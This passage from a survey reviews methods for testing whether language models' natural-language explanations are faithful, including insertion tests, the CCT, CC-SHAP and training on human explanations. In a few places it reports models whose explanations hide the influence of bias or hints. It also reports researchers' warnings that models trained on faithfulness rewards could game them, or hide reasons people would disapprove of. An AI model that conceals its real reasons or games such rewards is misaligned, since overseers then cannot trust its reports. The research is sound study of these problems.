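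A wrong prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, since the observer and the model may rely on different information. If a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model wrongly classes pigs as non-omnivores, it may answer that pigs can't use them even though the explanation describes its reasoning accurately. Chen and colleagues still tell observers to rely on human knowledge, because checking the model's information for every new question would take too long. This rule is sensible for measuring whether an explanation helps people, but some faithful explanations will fail the test.

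## Tests that change the input and watch the explanation

A prediction test can miss an unfaithful explanation if the stated reason and the real one predict the same answer to every question in the test. Intervention tests are designed to find such cases. A researcher changes the input, then checks whether the model's answer changes and whether the explanation changes to match.

Researchers take the questions for these tests from e-SNLI, CoS-E, ECQA and similar datasets, but they check the model's explanations against its own behaviour rather than against the human explanations. If adding the word "blue" to a sentence changes the model's label, the label depends on that word, even if no annotator would have mentioned it. The human explanations still matter indirectly, because many of the tested models learned to explain their answers by imitating them.

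### Contradictory explanations

In *Make Up Your Mind!* (2019), Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues searched for inputs that make a model contradict one of its own explanations. They tested the explain-then-predict pipeline that had produced the best explanations in the e-SNLI paper.

In one pair, the premise is that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair, and the hypothesis is that a guy is outside in the snow. The pipeline labelled this an entailment and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." The search for a contradiction has three steps:

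1. A program rewrites the explanation as statements that contradict it. It either removes "not" or moves the content from one label's usual wording to another's, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. Another model, which has learned to work backwards from explanations, reads the premise and a contradictory statement and writes a hypothesis that might produce that statement.
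3. The pipeline explains the premise with this new hypothesis. The search succeeds if the explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

For the snowboarder, the new hypothesis was "The guy is outside." The pipeline labelled it a contradiction and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search started from the 9,824 test pairs and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. The researchers read 100 of the 540 and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.51% of the test set. This is probably an underestimate, because the search missed any contradiction that the pipeline worded differently. They also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none, so a model can seem consistent to someone who only reads samples of its output.

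A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but the explanations may still be faithful. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues imagine a model that answers questions about a photograph of a dog. It answers that there is an animal because there is a dog, but that there is no husky because there is no dog. If the model recognised the dog only while processing the question about animals, both explanations accurately describe a faulty process. The explanation about the snowboarder may also be faithful. The part of the pipeline that chooses the label receives only the explanation, so the false statement about snowboarding did lead to the wrong label.

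### Noise and shared input words

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a model's answers and explanations depend on the same processing. They used a self-rationalising version of T5, trained on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E. In one test, they added random noise to the embeddings of the input words and gradually increased its variance. If the noise degraded only the answers or only the explanations, the two could not be closely linked inside the model.

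On CoS-E v1.0, both remained stable up to a variance of 15 but had broken down at 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" at 15, with a sensible explanation. At 20 its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger", and at 30 it repeated the word "indigestion". The other two datasets gave similar results.

In the other test, Wiegreffe and colleagues estimated each input word's importance to the model's answer by calculating how much a tiny change to the word's embedding would alter the score for that answer. They hid the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, retrained the model on the remaining text, and measured how much the explanations worsened. Then they repeated the procedure with the words most important to the explanation and measured how much the accuracy of the answers fell. In both cases, performance fell more than when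 they hid random words.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The imagined system that labels the stick pair from the word "empty-handed" could pass both tests even though the stick never influenced its label. Enough noise would disrupt both the part that chooses the label and the part that writes about the stick, so the label and the explanation might well fail together. Hiding "empty-handed" would also harm both, because the explanation discusses that word too.

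### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) designed a test for individual explanations. They insert a word or short phrase into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation contains none of the inserted words, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

One premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony around him, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the researchers added "blue" to make the hypothesis "A tall person in a blue suit", the prediction changed to "contradiction". The obvious reason is that the suit is black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

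To find such cases, they trained a T5 model to generate insertions that would change the label, with four insertions at each of four positions in every input. They also tried inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, again with four words at each of four positions. The table combines the results of both methods and gives the range across four kinds of explaining model. In ComVE, a model picks which of two sentences violates common sense.

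| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those where the explanation omitted it | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e-SNLI** | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| **CoS-E v1.0** | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| **ComVE** | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

These figures measure how often a search found at least one failure, not how often the models' ordinary explanations are unfaithful. A longer search would find more failures, as Atanasova and colleagues point out. The test also covers only the explanation of the altered input, so it doesn't show whether "not all men are tall" was the model's reason for its original answer.

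An inserted word could also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. An explanation that mentioned only that part would be accurate but would fail the test. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not check. They looked through 800 explanations for any that referred to the inserted words in other terms, which the program would have missed, and found none.

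The differences between datasets may reflect the length of the explanations more than their faithfulness. A model that imitates CoS-E's very short explanations has little room to mention an inserted word, while a model trained on e-SNLI will tend to repeat parts of its input, as the annotators did.

The four kinds of model follow the designs that Hase and colleagues compared, and none was consistently the most faithful. Camburu and colleagues had suggested in the e-SNLI paper that a pipeline that explains before answering might be more faithful than a single model. This was true in most comparisons, but not all.

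### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues also used common patterns in e-SNLI explanations to test whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the model's answer. In one example, the premise describes people standing and talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they "are having a chat before going into the work building". The model chose "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat."

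A program turned the two statements in this explanation into a new pair, with "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. If the stated reason had been enough for a neutral label, the model should have labelled this pair neutral too, but it chose "entailment". The original neutral label probably came from the detail about the work building, which the explanation leaves out.

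The program could build a new pair from only 39% to 45% of the explanations, because many of the extracted phrases were not full sentences. Depending on the model, the label changed for 7.7% to 9.7% of all test pairs, or 17% to 24% of the pairs that the program could rebuild. On ComVE, the program could rebuild every item, and the answer changed for 23% to 40% of them. The researchers found no way to apply the test to CoS-E.

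A changed answer is stronger evidence against an e-SNLI explanation than against a CoS-E one, because e-SNLI explanations are usually self-contained. The CoS-E explanation "Backpacks are used on hikes", for example, doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the question about the hiker's food. The rebuilt sentences are also shorter and plainer than most real ones, and a model may label them differently for that reason alone.

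### A loophole in the insertion test

A model can pass the insertion test by repeating its entire input as the explanation, because the copy will contain whatever word the researchers inserted. If the model had explained the musician pair by copying out both sentences, it would have mentioned "blue" and passed without indicating that the colour mattered more than the bowtie or the symphony.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identified this loophole. It argues that a useful explanation has to mention what mattered and leave out what didn't. The insertion test can't measure the second because it ignores every insertion that leaves the answer unchanged.

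They also criticise the test for recording only whether the top answer changed. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts as important if it makes that label the model's top choice. Raising a label's probability from 1% to 49% is a far larger effect, but the test ignores it if the label is still not the top choice.

### Correlating influence with mention

Siegel and colleagues designed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT) to fix both problems. It uses all the insertions and measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

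They measure an insertion's influence, *I*, by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after it:

*I* = ½ × the sum, over all answers, of |probability after − probability before|

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that three people ride in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. The language model Llama 2 70B gave "neutral" a probability of 75.0%, "contradiction" 23.6% and "entailment" 0.1%. After the researchers changed "horses" in the premise to "joyous horses", "neutral" fell to 4.9%, "contradiction" rose to 94.4% and "entailment" stayed the same. The influence of the added word is therefore ½ × (0.701 + 0.708), or about 0.70. The model's new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny". Because it includes "joyous", the mention score, *M*, is 1; otherwise *M* would have been 0.

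The test score is the correlation between *I* and *M* over many insertions:

CCT = Σ(*I* − mean *I*)(*M* − mean *M*) / √[Σ(*I* − mean *I*)² × Σ(*M* − mean *M*)²]

Suppose there are four insertions, and the explanations mention only the two that had a large effect.

| Insertion | Influence *I* | Mention *M* | *I* − 0.3 | *M* − 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
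| **B** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| **C** | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| **D** | 0.0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.50. The squared differences add up to 0.26 for influence and 1 for mention, so the score is 0.50 / √(0.26 × 1), or about 0.98. It falls just short of 1 because a mention is all or nothing while influence varies by degree. If the explanations had mentioned A and C instead, the score would have been about 0.20.

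A model that repeats its whole input mentions all four words. Every value of *M* − mean *M* is then zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. The same model would get a perfect result on the original insertion test.

Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. Each prompt contained 20 examples with human explanations, and the models either answered first or explained first. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the inputs, then used another language model to filter out most of the nonsensical results. The first number in each table cell is the result of the original test, the percentage of answer-changing insertions that were missing from the explanation. The second is the CCT score.

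| Model | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7B, answers first** | 32.5% / 0.245 | 30.4% / 0.047 | 81.3% / 0.040 |
| **7B, explains first** | 43.5% / 0.141 | 31.7% / 0.065 | 78.7% / 0.125 |
| **13B, answers first** | 39.4% / 0.227 | 28.6% / 0.055 | 82.0% / 0.036 |
| **13B, explains first** | 45.5% / 0.189 | 30.2% / 0.036 | 78.4% / 0.201 |
| **70B, answers first** | 29.3% / 0.411 | 24.1% / 0.083 | 70.0% / 0.172 |
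| **70B, explains first** | 37.2% / 0.304 | 28.8% / 0.038 | 69.2% / 0.238 |

The loophole affects results on ECQA. The models' explanations there leave out the fewest influential words, so they score as the most faithful on the original test, but their CCT scores are close to zero. The models had learned from ECQA's long human explanations to repeat much of the question and its answer choices, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not these had any effect.

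The scores on e-SNLI are better but still modest. Even at the highest score, 0.411, an insertion's influence accounts for only about 17% of the variation in whether the explanation mentions it. Explaining before answering lowered the score on e-SNLI and raised it on ComVE, so these results don't support a general preference for either order.

The human-written examples in the prompt also affect these scores, and Siegel and colleagues warn that they can affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model does.

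The CCT also has some of the weaknesses of the original test. It covers only single adjectives and adverbs, and it checks whether a word appears, not how the explanation uses it. For example, when the researchers changed "a person" to "a takeout person" in one hypothesis, Llama 2 70B switched from "entailment" to "neutral", with the explanation that a bald person in green clothing "does not imply that they are a takeout person". This is a reasonable response to an odd phrase, but an incoherent sentence containing "takeout" would have received the same credit.

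### Model size and instruction tuning

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. It proved that a model can get a perfect score on the original insertion test even if whether it mentions an inserted word is statistically unrelated to how much that word influenced its answer. Such a model's expected score on the CCT is at most zero.

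They found the same kind of loophole in the tests in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). In these tests, a model identifies or redacts the words that matter to its answer, and a further query checks whether the answer depends on them. The model can choose any number of words, so it could choose all of them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy found that faithfulness varied greatly between models and datasets, and concluded that people can't generally trust these explanations.

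The 2025 study also simplified the CCT. Its phi-CCT records only whether the top answer changed, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. Across the models and settings in the study, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores, so using probabilities made less difference than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. The original insertion test accounted for only 9%, so the more important improvement was including insertions that had no effect.

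Both correlational scores depend on how often insertions change the answer. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the insertions that change its answer and 20% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, its phi-CCT is 0.60. If only 1.4% do, as for one large model on ComVE, the score falls to about 0.17, because most of the inserted words it mentions didn't change the answer. Scores on different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and part of the gap between e-SNLI and ComVE could come from this.

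To avoid the problem, Siegel and colleagues introduced F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they measure the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention and the share of unimportant ones. F-AUROC combines these rates into a score from 0.5, when the model mentions influential insertions as often as unimportant ones, to 1, when it can mention all the influential insertions and no others. The score doesn't depend on how common influential insertions are.

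Larger models scored higher than smaller ones within each family, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the underlying task. Even large models sometimes failed. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. It labeled "An older man is outdoors" neutral with 99.8% confidence. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", it switched to entailment with 93.8% confidence. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, although the man was also sweeping in the original version.

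Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests instead of just continuing a text, scored higher on ECQA, but models that had only imitated human explanations scored higher on e-SNLI. Explanation length may account for both results. Compared with what instruction-tuned models usually write, the imitated explanations are shorter on e-SNLI and longer on ECQA, and short explanations tend to get higher correlational scores when few insertions affect the model's prediction.

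Siegel and colleagues also raise a doubt about their main result, because on an ordinary commonsense task the reasoning people find most natural may also be the most accurate. A capable model could then answer using that reasoning and separately produce a human-sounding explanation that happens to match. Scores would rise with model size even if the models could not report their own processing. The researchers suggest testing models on tasks with several plausible routes to the answer, and on tasks that give a model an incentive to hide its reasoning.

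More recent evidence on model size is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which uses prediction tests, found that explanations improved steadily with size among Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among commercial models. Its overall conclusion held when it used the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations they give to users, and stronger reasoning brought little improvement.

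*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a much stronger trend. It had models explain an answer by editing the input so that their own answer would change. Model size had a correlation of 0.87 with how often the edits changed the answer, and larger models' edits also overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked. But a capable model can do this task without knowing anything about how it reached its original answer. It can more easily write an input with a different correct answer and then answer that input correctly.

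### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A faithful model has to be self-consistent, but an unfaithful model can be too if it uses separate parameters to answer and to explain.

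The CC-SHAP measure compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. To calculate a word's contribution, a program hides different combinations of input words and measures how the probability of the model's output changes when the word is included. The average change is the word's Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. The program converts these values to proportions and averages them over all the words in the output. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the proportions for the answer and those for the explanation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

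Suppose the imagined system's label depends only on "empty-handed", while its explanation depends 70% on "stick" and 30% on "empty-handed". The contributions of "stick" and "empty-handed" are then (0, 1) for the label and (0.7, 0.3) for the explanation. Their cosine similarity is 0.3 / √(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.39. If the label and explanation depended on the two words in the same proportions, the score would be 1. CC-SHAP would detect part of the problem without anyone guessing which change to the input would expose it.

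Parcalabescu and Frank compared eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, hardly reacted to changes in its input, so it almost always passed the tests that reward a stable answer and almost never passed those that require the answer to change. CC-SHAP scores for explanations given after the answer on e-SNLI were low, between −0.11 and 0.18. They agreed best with the insertion test. The study found no clear link between model size and self-consistency.

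Siegel and colleagues reply in their 2024 paper that if changing part of the input alters the model's output, the model's reasoning depends on that part, and an explanation may or may not reflect that dependence. They add that tests that look inside a model are not automatically more reliable. For example, one method for detecting a model's knowledge from its internal activity turned out to pick up features unrelated to knowledge.

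The reply is convincing for explanations that fail. If "greyish" changed the label and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out something that mattered, whatever happened inside the model. The objection is stronger for explanations that pass, because an explanation can mention a word without describing its role correctly. CC-SHAP has a similar limitation, since a model could draw on the same words for its answer and its explanation but connect them differently. For example, it could associate "stick" and "empty-handed" with a label and then write about hands. CC-SHAP doesn't examine the model's internal workings directly either, because Shapley values come from hiding words and observing the output. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their measure tests self-consistency, and say that nobody has yet found a true measure of faithfulness.

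### Testing the tests

If two tests disagree about an explanation, researchers need a way to tell which is right. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created cases where they had good reason to know whether an explanation was faithful. They edited one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the Berlin copy and unfaithful to the London one.

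A good test should give the faithful explanation in a pair a higher score than the unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs in which a test does this its diagnosticity. They evaluated seven tests on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. The tests were random word insertion, simulatability, CC-SHAP and four that alter the model's written reasoning. All of them often did no better than chance.

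This result matters for prediction tests as well as intervention tests, but it has limits. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by stating the false fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations to fit those edits. A model given a prompt saying that Berlin is the capital might still rely partly on what it learned in training, and then the supposedly faithful explanation would not be fully faithful. The researchers also checked how reliable the edits were and tried a method that changes the model's parameters.

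Measures with continuous scores did better than those with yes-or-no results. This may be partly because a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same result, and the paper's formula counts a tie as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava did not test the CCT, which scores a whole set of explanations, so it can't be used to compare two explanations of the same answer.

### Changing what the input means

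Random adjectives are easy to insert, but they seldom represent what people care about, and inserting them can't show whether a model relied on something already in the question. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) changes whole concepts instead. A second language model rewrites the question to change one concept, such as a person's sex or a patient's symptom, while keeping the text realistic. A statistical model then estimates how much each concept affected the answers, for individual questions and across the dataset.

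They define faithfulness as how well the concepts that influenced the answer match those the explanation implies were influential. They found explanations that hid the influence of bias on answers to social bias questions, and explanations of medical answers that made misleading claims about which evidence mattered. This approach could also expose the system that labels the stick pair, if the rewritten premise left the person holding nothing.

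Some studies plant a hint whose influence a model might have reason not to mention. Turpin and colleagues (2023) suggested a wrong answer in the prompt, or arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always A. Parcalabescu and Frank describe this test as counting the model's reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it. They object that a model may not recognise the hint's influence, and that someone has to read the reasoning to check whether it mentions the hint. Siegel and colleagues describe a later study of eight leading models that looked for unmentioned influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It found known biases, including race, sex and religion, and less expected ones such as fluency in Spanish and formality of writing.

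### Changing the explanation instead

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, added mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. If the answer stays the same after someone adds a mistake, the model may not have used that part of the reasoning.

Siegel and colleagues call this causal faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the text. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the text describes how the model decided. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it but may still accurately describe how the model reached it. A model could also depend on its written reasoning but use words in a way that people would misunderstand. Parcalabescu and Frank add that models can often answer without written reasoning, so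 a model that ignores a mistake in that reasoning may simply have worked from the question.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a variant of this test. The researchers give a model its own explanation as a paragraph and have it answer the question using that paragraph. They then have the paragraph minimally edited to support a different answer and check whether the model's answer changes to match. This shows whether the model responds to the claims in the explanation, but not whether those claims led to its original answer.

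### Using the tests as training targets

Some researchers now train models to do better on intervention tests. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model receives an original prompt and a changed version, makes a decision on each and explains it. It earns a reward for mentioning the change in its explanation if the change influenced the decision, or for leaving it out if it didn't. The reward approximates the phi-CCT, which can't be used as the reward itself because calculating it requires a whole dataset.

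The approximation brings back a loophole. If only 1.4% of changes affect the answer, a model that never mentions a change will earn the reward 98.6% of the time. Its phi-CCT would be undefined because its mentions never vary. This kind of training therefore needs plenty of changes that do affect the answer.

Siegel and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that models could find other ways to exploit even a correlational score. For example, a model could mention only adjectives and adverbs, since those are the words researchers insert. More worryingly, if the same training also rewards explanations that people like, the model could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its reasons.

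*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its training examples from a model's own behaviour. An attribution method estimates how much each input word contributed to an answer and selects a word, which the model then learns to give as its explanation. This training improved measured faithfulness on several classification tasks, and the improvement carried over to longer explanations and new tasks. However, the study tested mostly one-word explanations, which are much simpler than the sentences in e-SNLI or ECQA.

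## What training on human explanations teaches a model

Researchers who collected human explanations hoped that training on them would make models answer more accurately. On natural language inference and commonsense questions, the gains have been small or inconsistent. Models learn to write explanations, but they can learn to do this without changing how they choose their answers.

### Accuracy on e-SNLI

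Camburu and colleagues started from InferSent, an existing model that converts the premise and hypothesis into lists of numbers and predicts a label from them. They added a component that writes an explanation from the same numbers, and trained the whole model on a weighted sum of two errors:

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

The label loss is large when the model gives the gold label a low probability, and the explanation loss is large when it gives the annotator's words a low probability. The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the highest label accuracy on the validation set. Over five training runs, the new model averaged 83.96% label accuracy on the test pairs, compared with 84.01% for InferSent without explanations. The runs varied by about 0.25 points, so learning to explain made no detectable difference to label accuracy.

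The explain-then-predict pipelines did worse, at 81.59% without attention and 81.71% with it. Most of the loss must come from faults in the generated explanations, because a model that reads only the explanation, like the second model in these pipelines, nearly always predicts the right label from a human explanation.

Training on explanations might still improve a model in ways that SNLI accuracy doesn't show. Camburu and colleagues reused the part of the model that converts sentences into numbers for ten other tasks, such as classifying movie reviews. It did significantly better than the original InferSent on four tasks and worse on one. As a control, they trained another version to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of writing an explanation, and this version did worse on six tasks and better on two. The benefit therefore seems to come from the explanations and not just from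 practice at writing, but it was small. On one sentence-similarity test, for example, the correlation with the correct scores rose from 0.65 to 0.68.

Training on explanations barely improved inference on other kinds of text. On MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs from many genres of written and spoken English, the model scored 57.16% with explanation training and 57% without. The researchers also read its explanations for the first 100 pairs. Among the pairs it had labelled correctly, only 1.92% of the explanations were correct, so its labels evidently did not depend on its having a good explanation.

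### Accuracy on CoS-E

Rajani and colleagues reported a much larger gain, of about 10 points over the previous best score on the v1.0 test questions. In their pipeline, GPT, an early OpenAI language model, writes an explanation, and BERT reads it along with the question and the choices. They also tried a simpler method, in which BERT reads human explanations during training but has none during testing.

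| CommonsenseQA questions | No explanations | Human explanations, training only | GPT's explanations, training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **v1.0, development set** | 63.8% | 65.5% | 72.6% |
| **v1.0, test set** | 54.8% (earlier GPT model) | 60.2% | 64.7% |
| **v1.11, test set** | 56.7% | 58.2% | 55.7% |

The 10-point gain may overstate the effect of the explanations, because the previous best model was a version of GPT that answered the questions directly. On the development set, where BERT chooses the answer in every column, the gain is 8.8 points. Some of this could come from adding a second language model, regardless of what that model learned from the annotators. GPT was trained on a large amount of text before it was trained on CoS-E, and its sentences may pass some of that knowledge on to BERT.

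On v1.11, the pipeline scored one point below BERT alone, while human explanations during training raised BERT's score by 1.5 points. The test set has no more than about 1,300 questions, so either difference could be due to chance. Rajani and colleagues found no obvious problem with GPT's explanations, and many of the questions BERT got wrong came with an explanation containing the right answer. They suggest that BERT may need more explicit guidance towards the relevant part of the text. Generated explanations also lowered accuracy on two other multiple-choice datasets, by 0.6 and 0.3 points.

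The explanations can change BERT's answers, however. When the researchers rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. But this result doesn't show why GPT wrote one explanation and not another.

### When explanations help

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, studied why gains are so hard to achieve. A developer can use explanations as something for the model to write, as extra text for it to read, or as a constraint on what it learns. They thought the second use was the most promising, but a new question has no human explanation to read. Their system therefore searches the training data for explanations of similar items. If *x* is the new input, *y* a possible answer and *e* an explanation, the probability of the answer is

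*p*(*y* | *x*) = the sum, over the retrieved explanations, of *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*) × *p*(*e* | *x*)

The last term is the weight that the search gives to each explanation. During training, the system never retrieves the explanation written for the item it is training on, because that could leak the label.

They first tested the system on an artificial task in which explanations contain exactly the information a model needs. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and the first two determine which numbers to count. In one example, the sequence starts with 962 and 1, and the explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). Because the second integer is 1, the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. If it were 2, the label would depend on whether the sequence contains more 17s than 27s.

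With 5,000 training sequences and 500 different rules of this kind, a model without explanations reached about 62% accuracy. Retrieved explanations raised this to more than 98%, while ten times as many training sequences without explanations raised it to only 87%.

Human explanations had no similar effect. On e-SNLI, retrieval changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.51 points, depending on the number of training pairs, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Using all the labelled pairs instead of 5,000 raised accuracy from 84.83% to 91.06%. Retrieval made similarly little difference on two datasets about relations between people, places and things.

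Hase and Bansal concluded that retrieved explanations can help only under six conditions:

1. The model can work out relevant hidden information better from the input and explanation together than from the input alone.
2. Some easily computed feature links the explanations to new inputs.
3. An explanation of one item is useful for predicting the labels of others.
4. The model can interpret the explanations, or can learn to.
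5. The model that predicts labels is already fairly good before the search model starts training.
6. The search model is already fairly good before the label model starts training.

They could not tell which of these fails on e-SNLI. It may be the first, because a pretrained language model gains little from an explanation that a dog is an animal. They did not test CoS-E, but the third would probably fail there, because an explanation such as "Backpacks are used on hikes" helps with the question about the hiker's food but with few others.

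Another of their experiments tested whether explanations stop models from using shortcuts. The researchers made the relevant comparison and an irrelevant one agree in every training sequence, then tested the model on sequences where they agreed only half the time. Accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model would get by answering yes whenever either comparison favoured yes. Explanations that listed only the relevant numbers did not help. These numbers looked like more of the sequence, so nothing marked them as an instruction about what to count.

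A model that understands English might interpret written explanations better than this one interpreted numbers. But the experiment shows that a model can fail to use the right reason even when the training data states it. If "empty-handed" nearly always goes with a real contradiction in SNLI, a model can keep relying on that phrase even when its training data includes explanations about hands and sticks.

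### Explanations written by a larger model

A language model can now write the training explanations. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, to explain items from e-SNLI, CommonsenseQA and two other datasets. This required about ten worked examples per task in PaLM's prompt, instead of thousands of human annotations. They then trained a version of T5 with 220 million parameters on PaLM's explanations.

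Researchers have compared two ways of training T5 to explain its labels. In joint training, T5 writes the explanation and then the label as a single text. In multi-task training, a marker in the input determines whether it produces the label or the explanation, so developers who only need labels can skip generating explanations.

| Training method | e-SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels only** | 88.38% | 62.19% |
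| **Explanation and label as one text** | 88.88% | 61.37% |
| **Explanation and label as separate tasks** | 89.51% | 63.29% |

Multi-task training raised accuracy by about one point on both e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA. T5 trained this way on an eighth of the e-SNLI training set did better than T5 trained on the full set with labels alone. Explanations from a smaller, 20-billion-parameter model helped almost as much on CommonsenseQA (63.25% accuracy) and somewhat less on e-SNLI (89.12%).

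These results compare training on PaLM's explanations with training on labels alone, and earlier experiments with human explanations used different models and methods, so the results don't show that PaLM's explanations are better training material than the annotators' own. The gains were larger on the other two datasets, a harder set of inference pairs (6 points) and a set of arithmetic problems (2.9 points). This fits the first of Hase and Bansal's conditions, because when a task is hard for a small model, the model is more likely to lack the information an explanation supplies.

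### Why higher accuracy would not show faithfulness

If training on human explanations raised accuracy by ten points on every dataset, that would show that the explanations had taught the model something useful about the task, but not that the model's own explanations describe how it uses what it learned.

Hsieh and colleagues minimise the label loss plus a multiple of the explanation loss, essentially the sum that Camburu and colleagues used. The first term compares the model's label with the correct one, and the second compares its explanation with the one in the training data. Neither term compares the explanation with what led the model to its label, so a model can reduce both losses by getting better at two separate tasks.

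During training, Camburu and colleagues' first model received the gold label as the first word of each explanation. At test time, it received its own predicted label instead. The part that generated explanations therefore learned to justify whichever label it was given, including labels the rest of the model would not have predicted.

In Hsieh and colleagues' multi-task training, T5 produces the label and the explanation in response to separate requests, so it doesn't see one when it produces the other. Yet this method gave higher accuracy than having T5 write the explanation first and then the label. PaLM's mistakes could also cause mismatches in the training data. When PaLM explains a wrong answer and T5 learns the human label for the same item, that label is paired with an argument for a different one.

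If training on human explanations doesn't improve a model's accuracy, that doesn't prove the model's explanations are unfaithful. Hase and Bansal found it "surprising and possibly concerning" that models can learn to write coherent explanations with no effect on their task performance. The concern is reasonable, but accuracy is a crude measure of what the training changed. Two models can both score 84% and get different sentence pairs right, and a model could describe its reasoning accurately without reasoning any better.

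### NILE: one explanation for every label

Some designs try to make the answer depend on the explanation. In *NILE*, Sawan Kumar and Partha Talukdar argue that an ordinary explain-then-predict pipeline does not achieve this, because the second model can infer the label from the explanation's wording. Their system instead generates an explanation for every label before choosing one.

NILE uses three copies of GPT-2 to generate explanations, one for each label. Each copy is trained only on human explanations for pairs with that label. For the pair about the stick, one copy would generate an explanation supporting entailment, another contradiction and the third neutral, whichever label was correct. A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa then takes the sentence pair and the explanations as input, scores the three labels and outputs the highest-scoring one.

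Kumar and Talukdar tried three versions of the classifier. The "independent" version scores each explanation separately. The "aggregate" version also counts evidence against a label, so a bad entailment explanation, such as "A dog is a cat", supports contradiction. The "append" version reads all three explanations as one text.

A comparison system chooses the label from the sentence pair alone and then displays the explanation from that label's writer. It labelled 91.49% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 90.73% for independent NILE and 90.91% for aggregate NILE. Making the label depend on the explanations therefore lowered accuracy by less than one point. The drop was larger on MultiNLI, where NILE scored about 73% and the comparison system 79.29%.

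NILE and the comparison system use the same three models to generate explanations, but in the comparison system the explanations have no influence on the label. Annotators rated the two systems' explanations about equally: on the first 100 SNLI test pairs, they judged an average of 81.4 explanations correct for the comparison system and between 81.4 and 82.4 for NILE.

### NILE's tests of faithfulness

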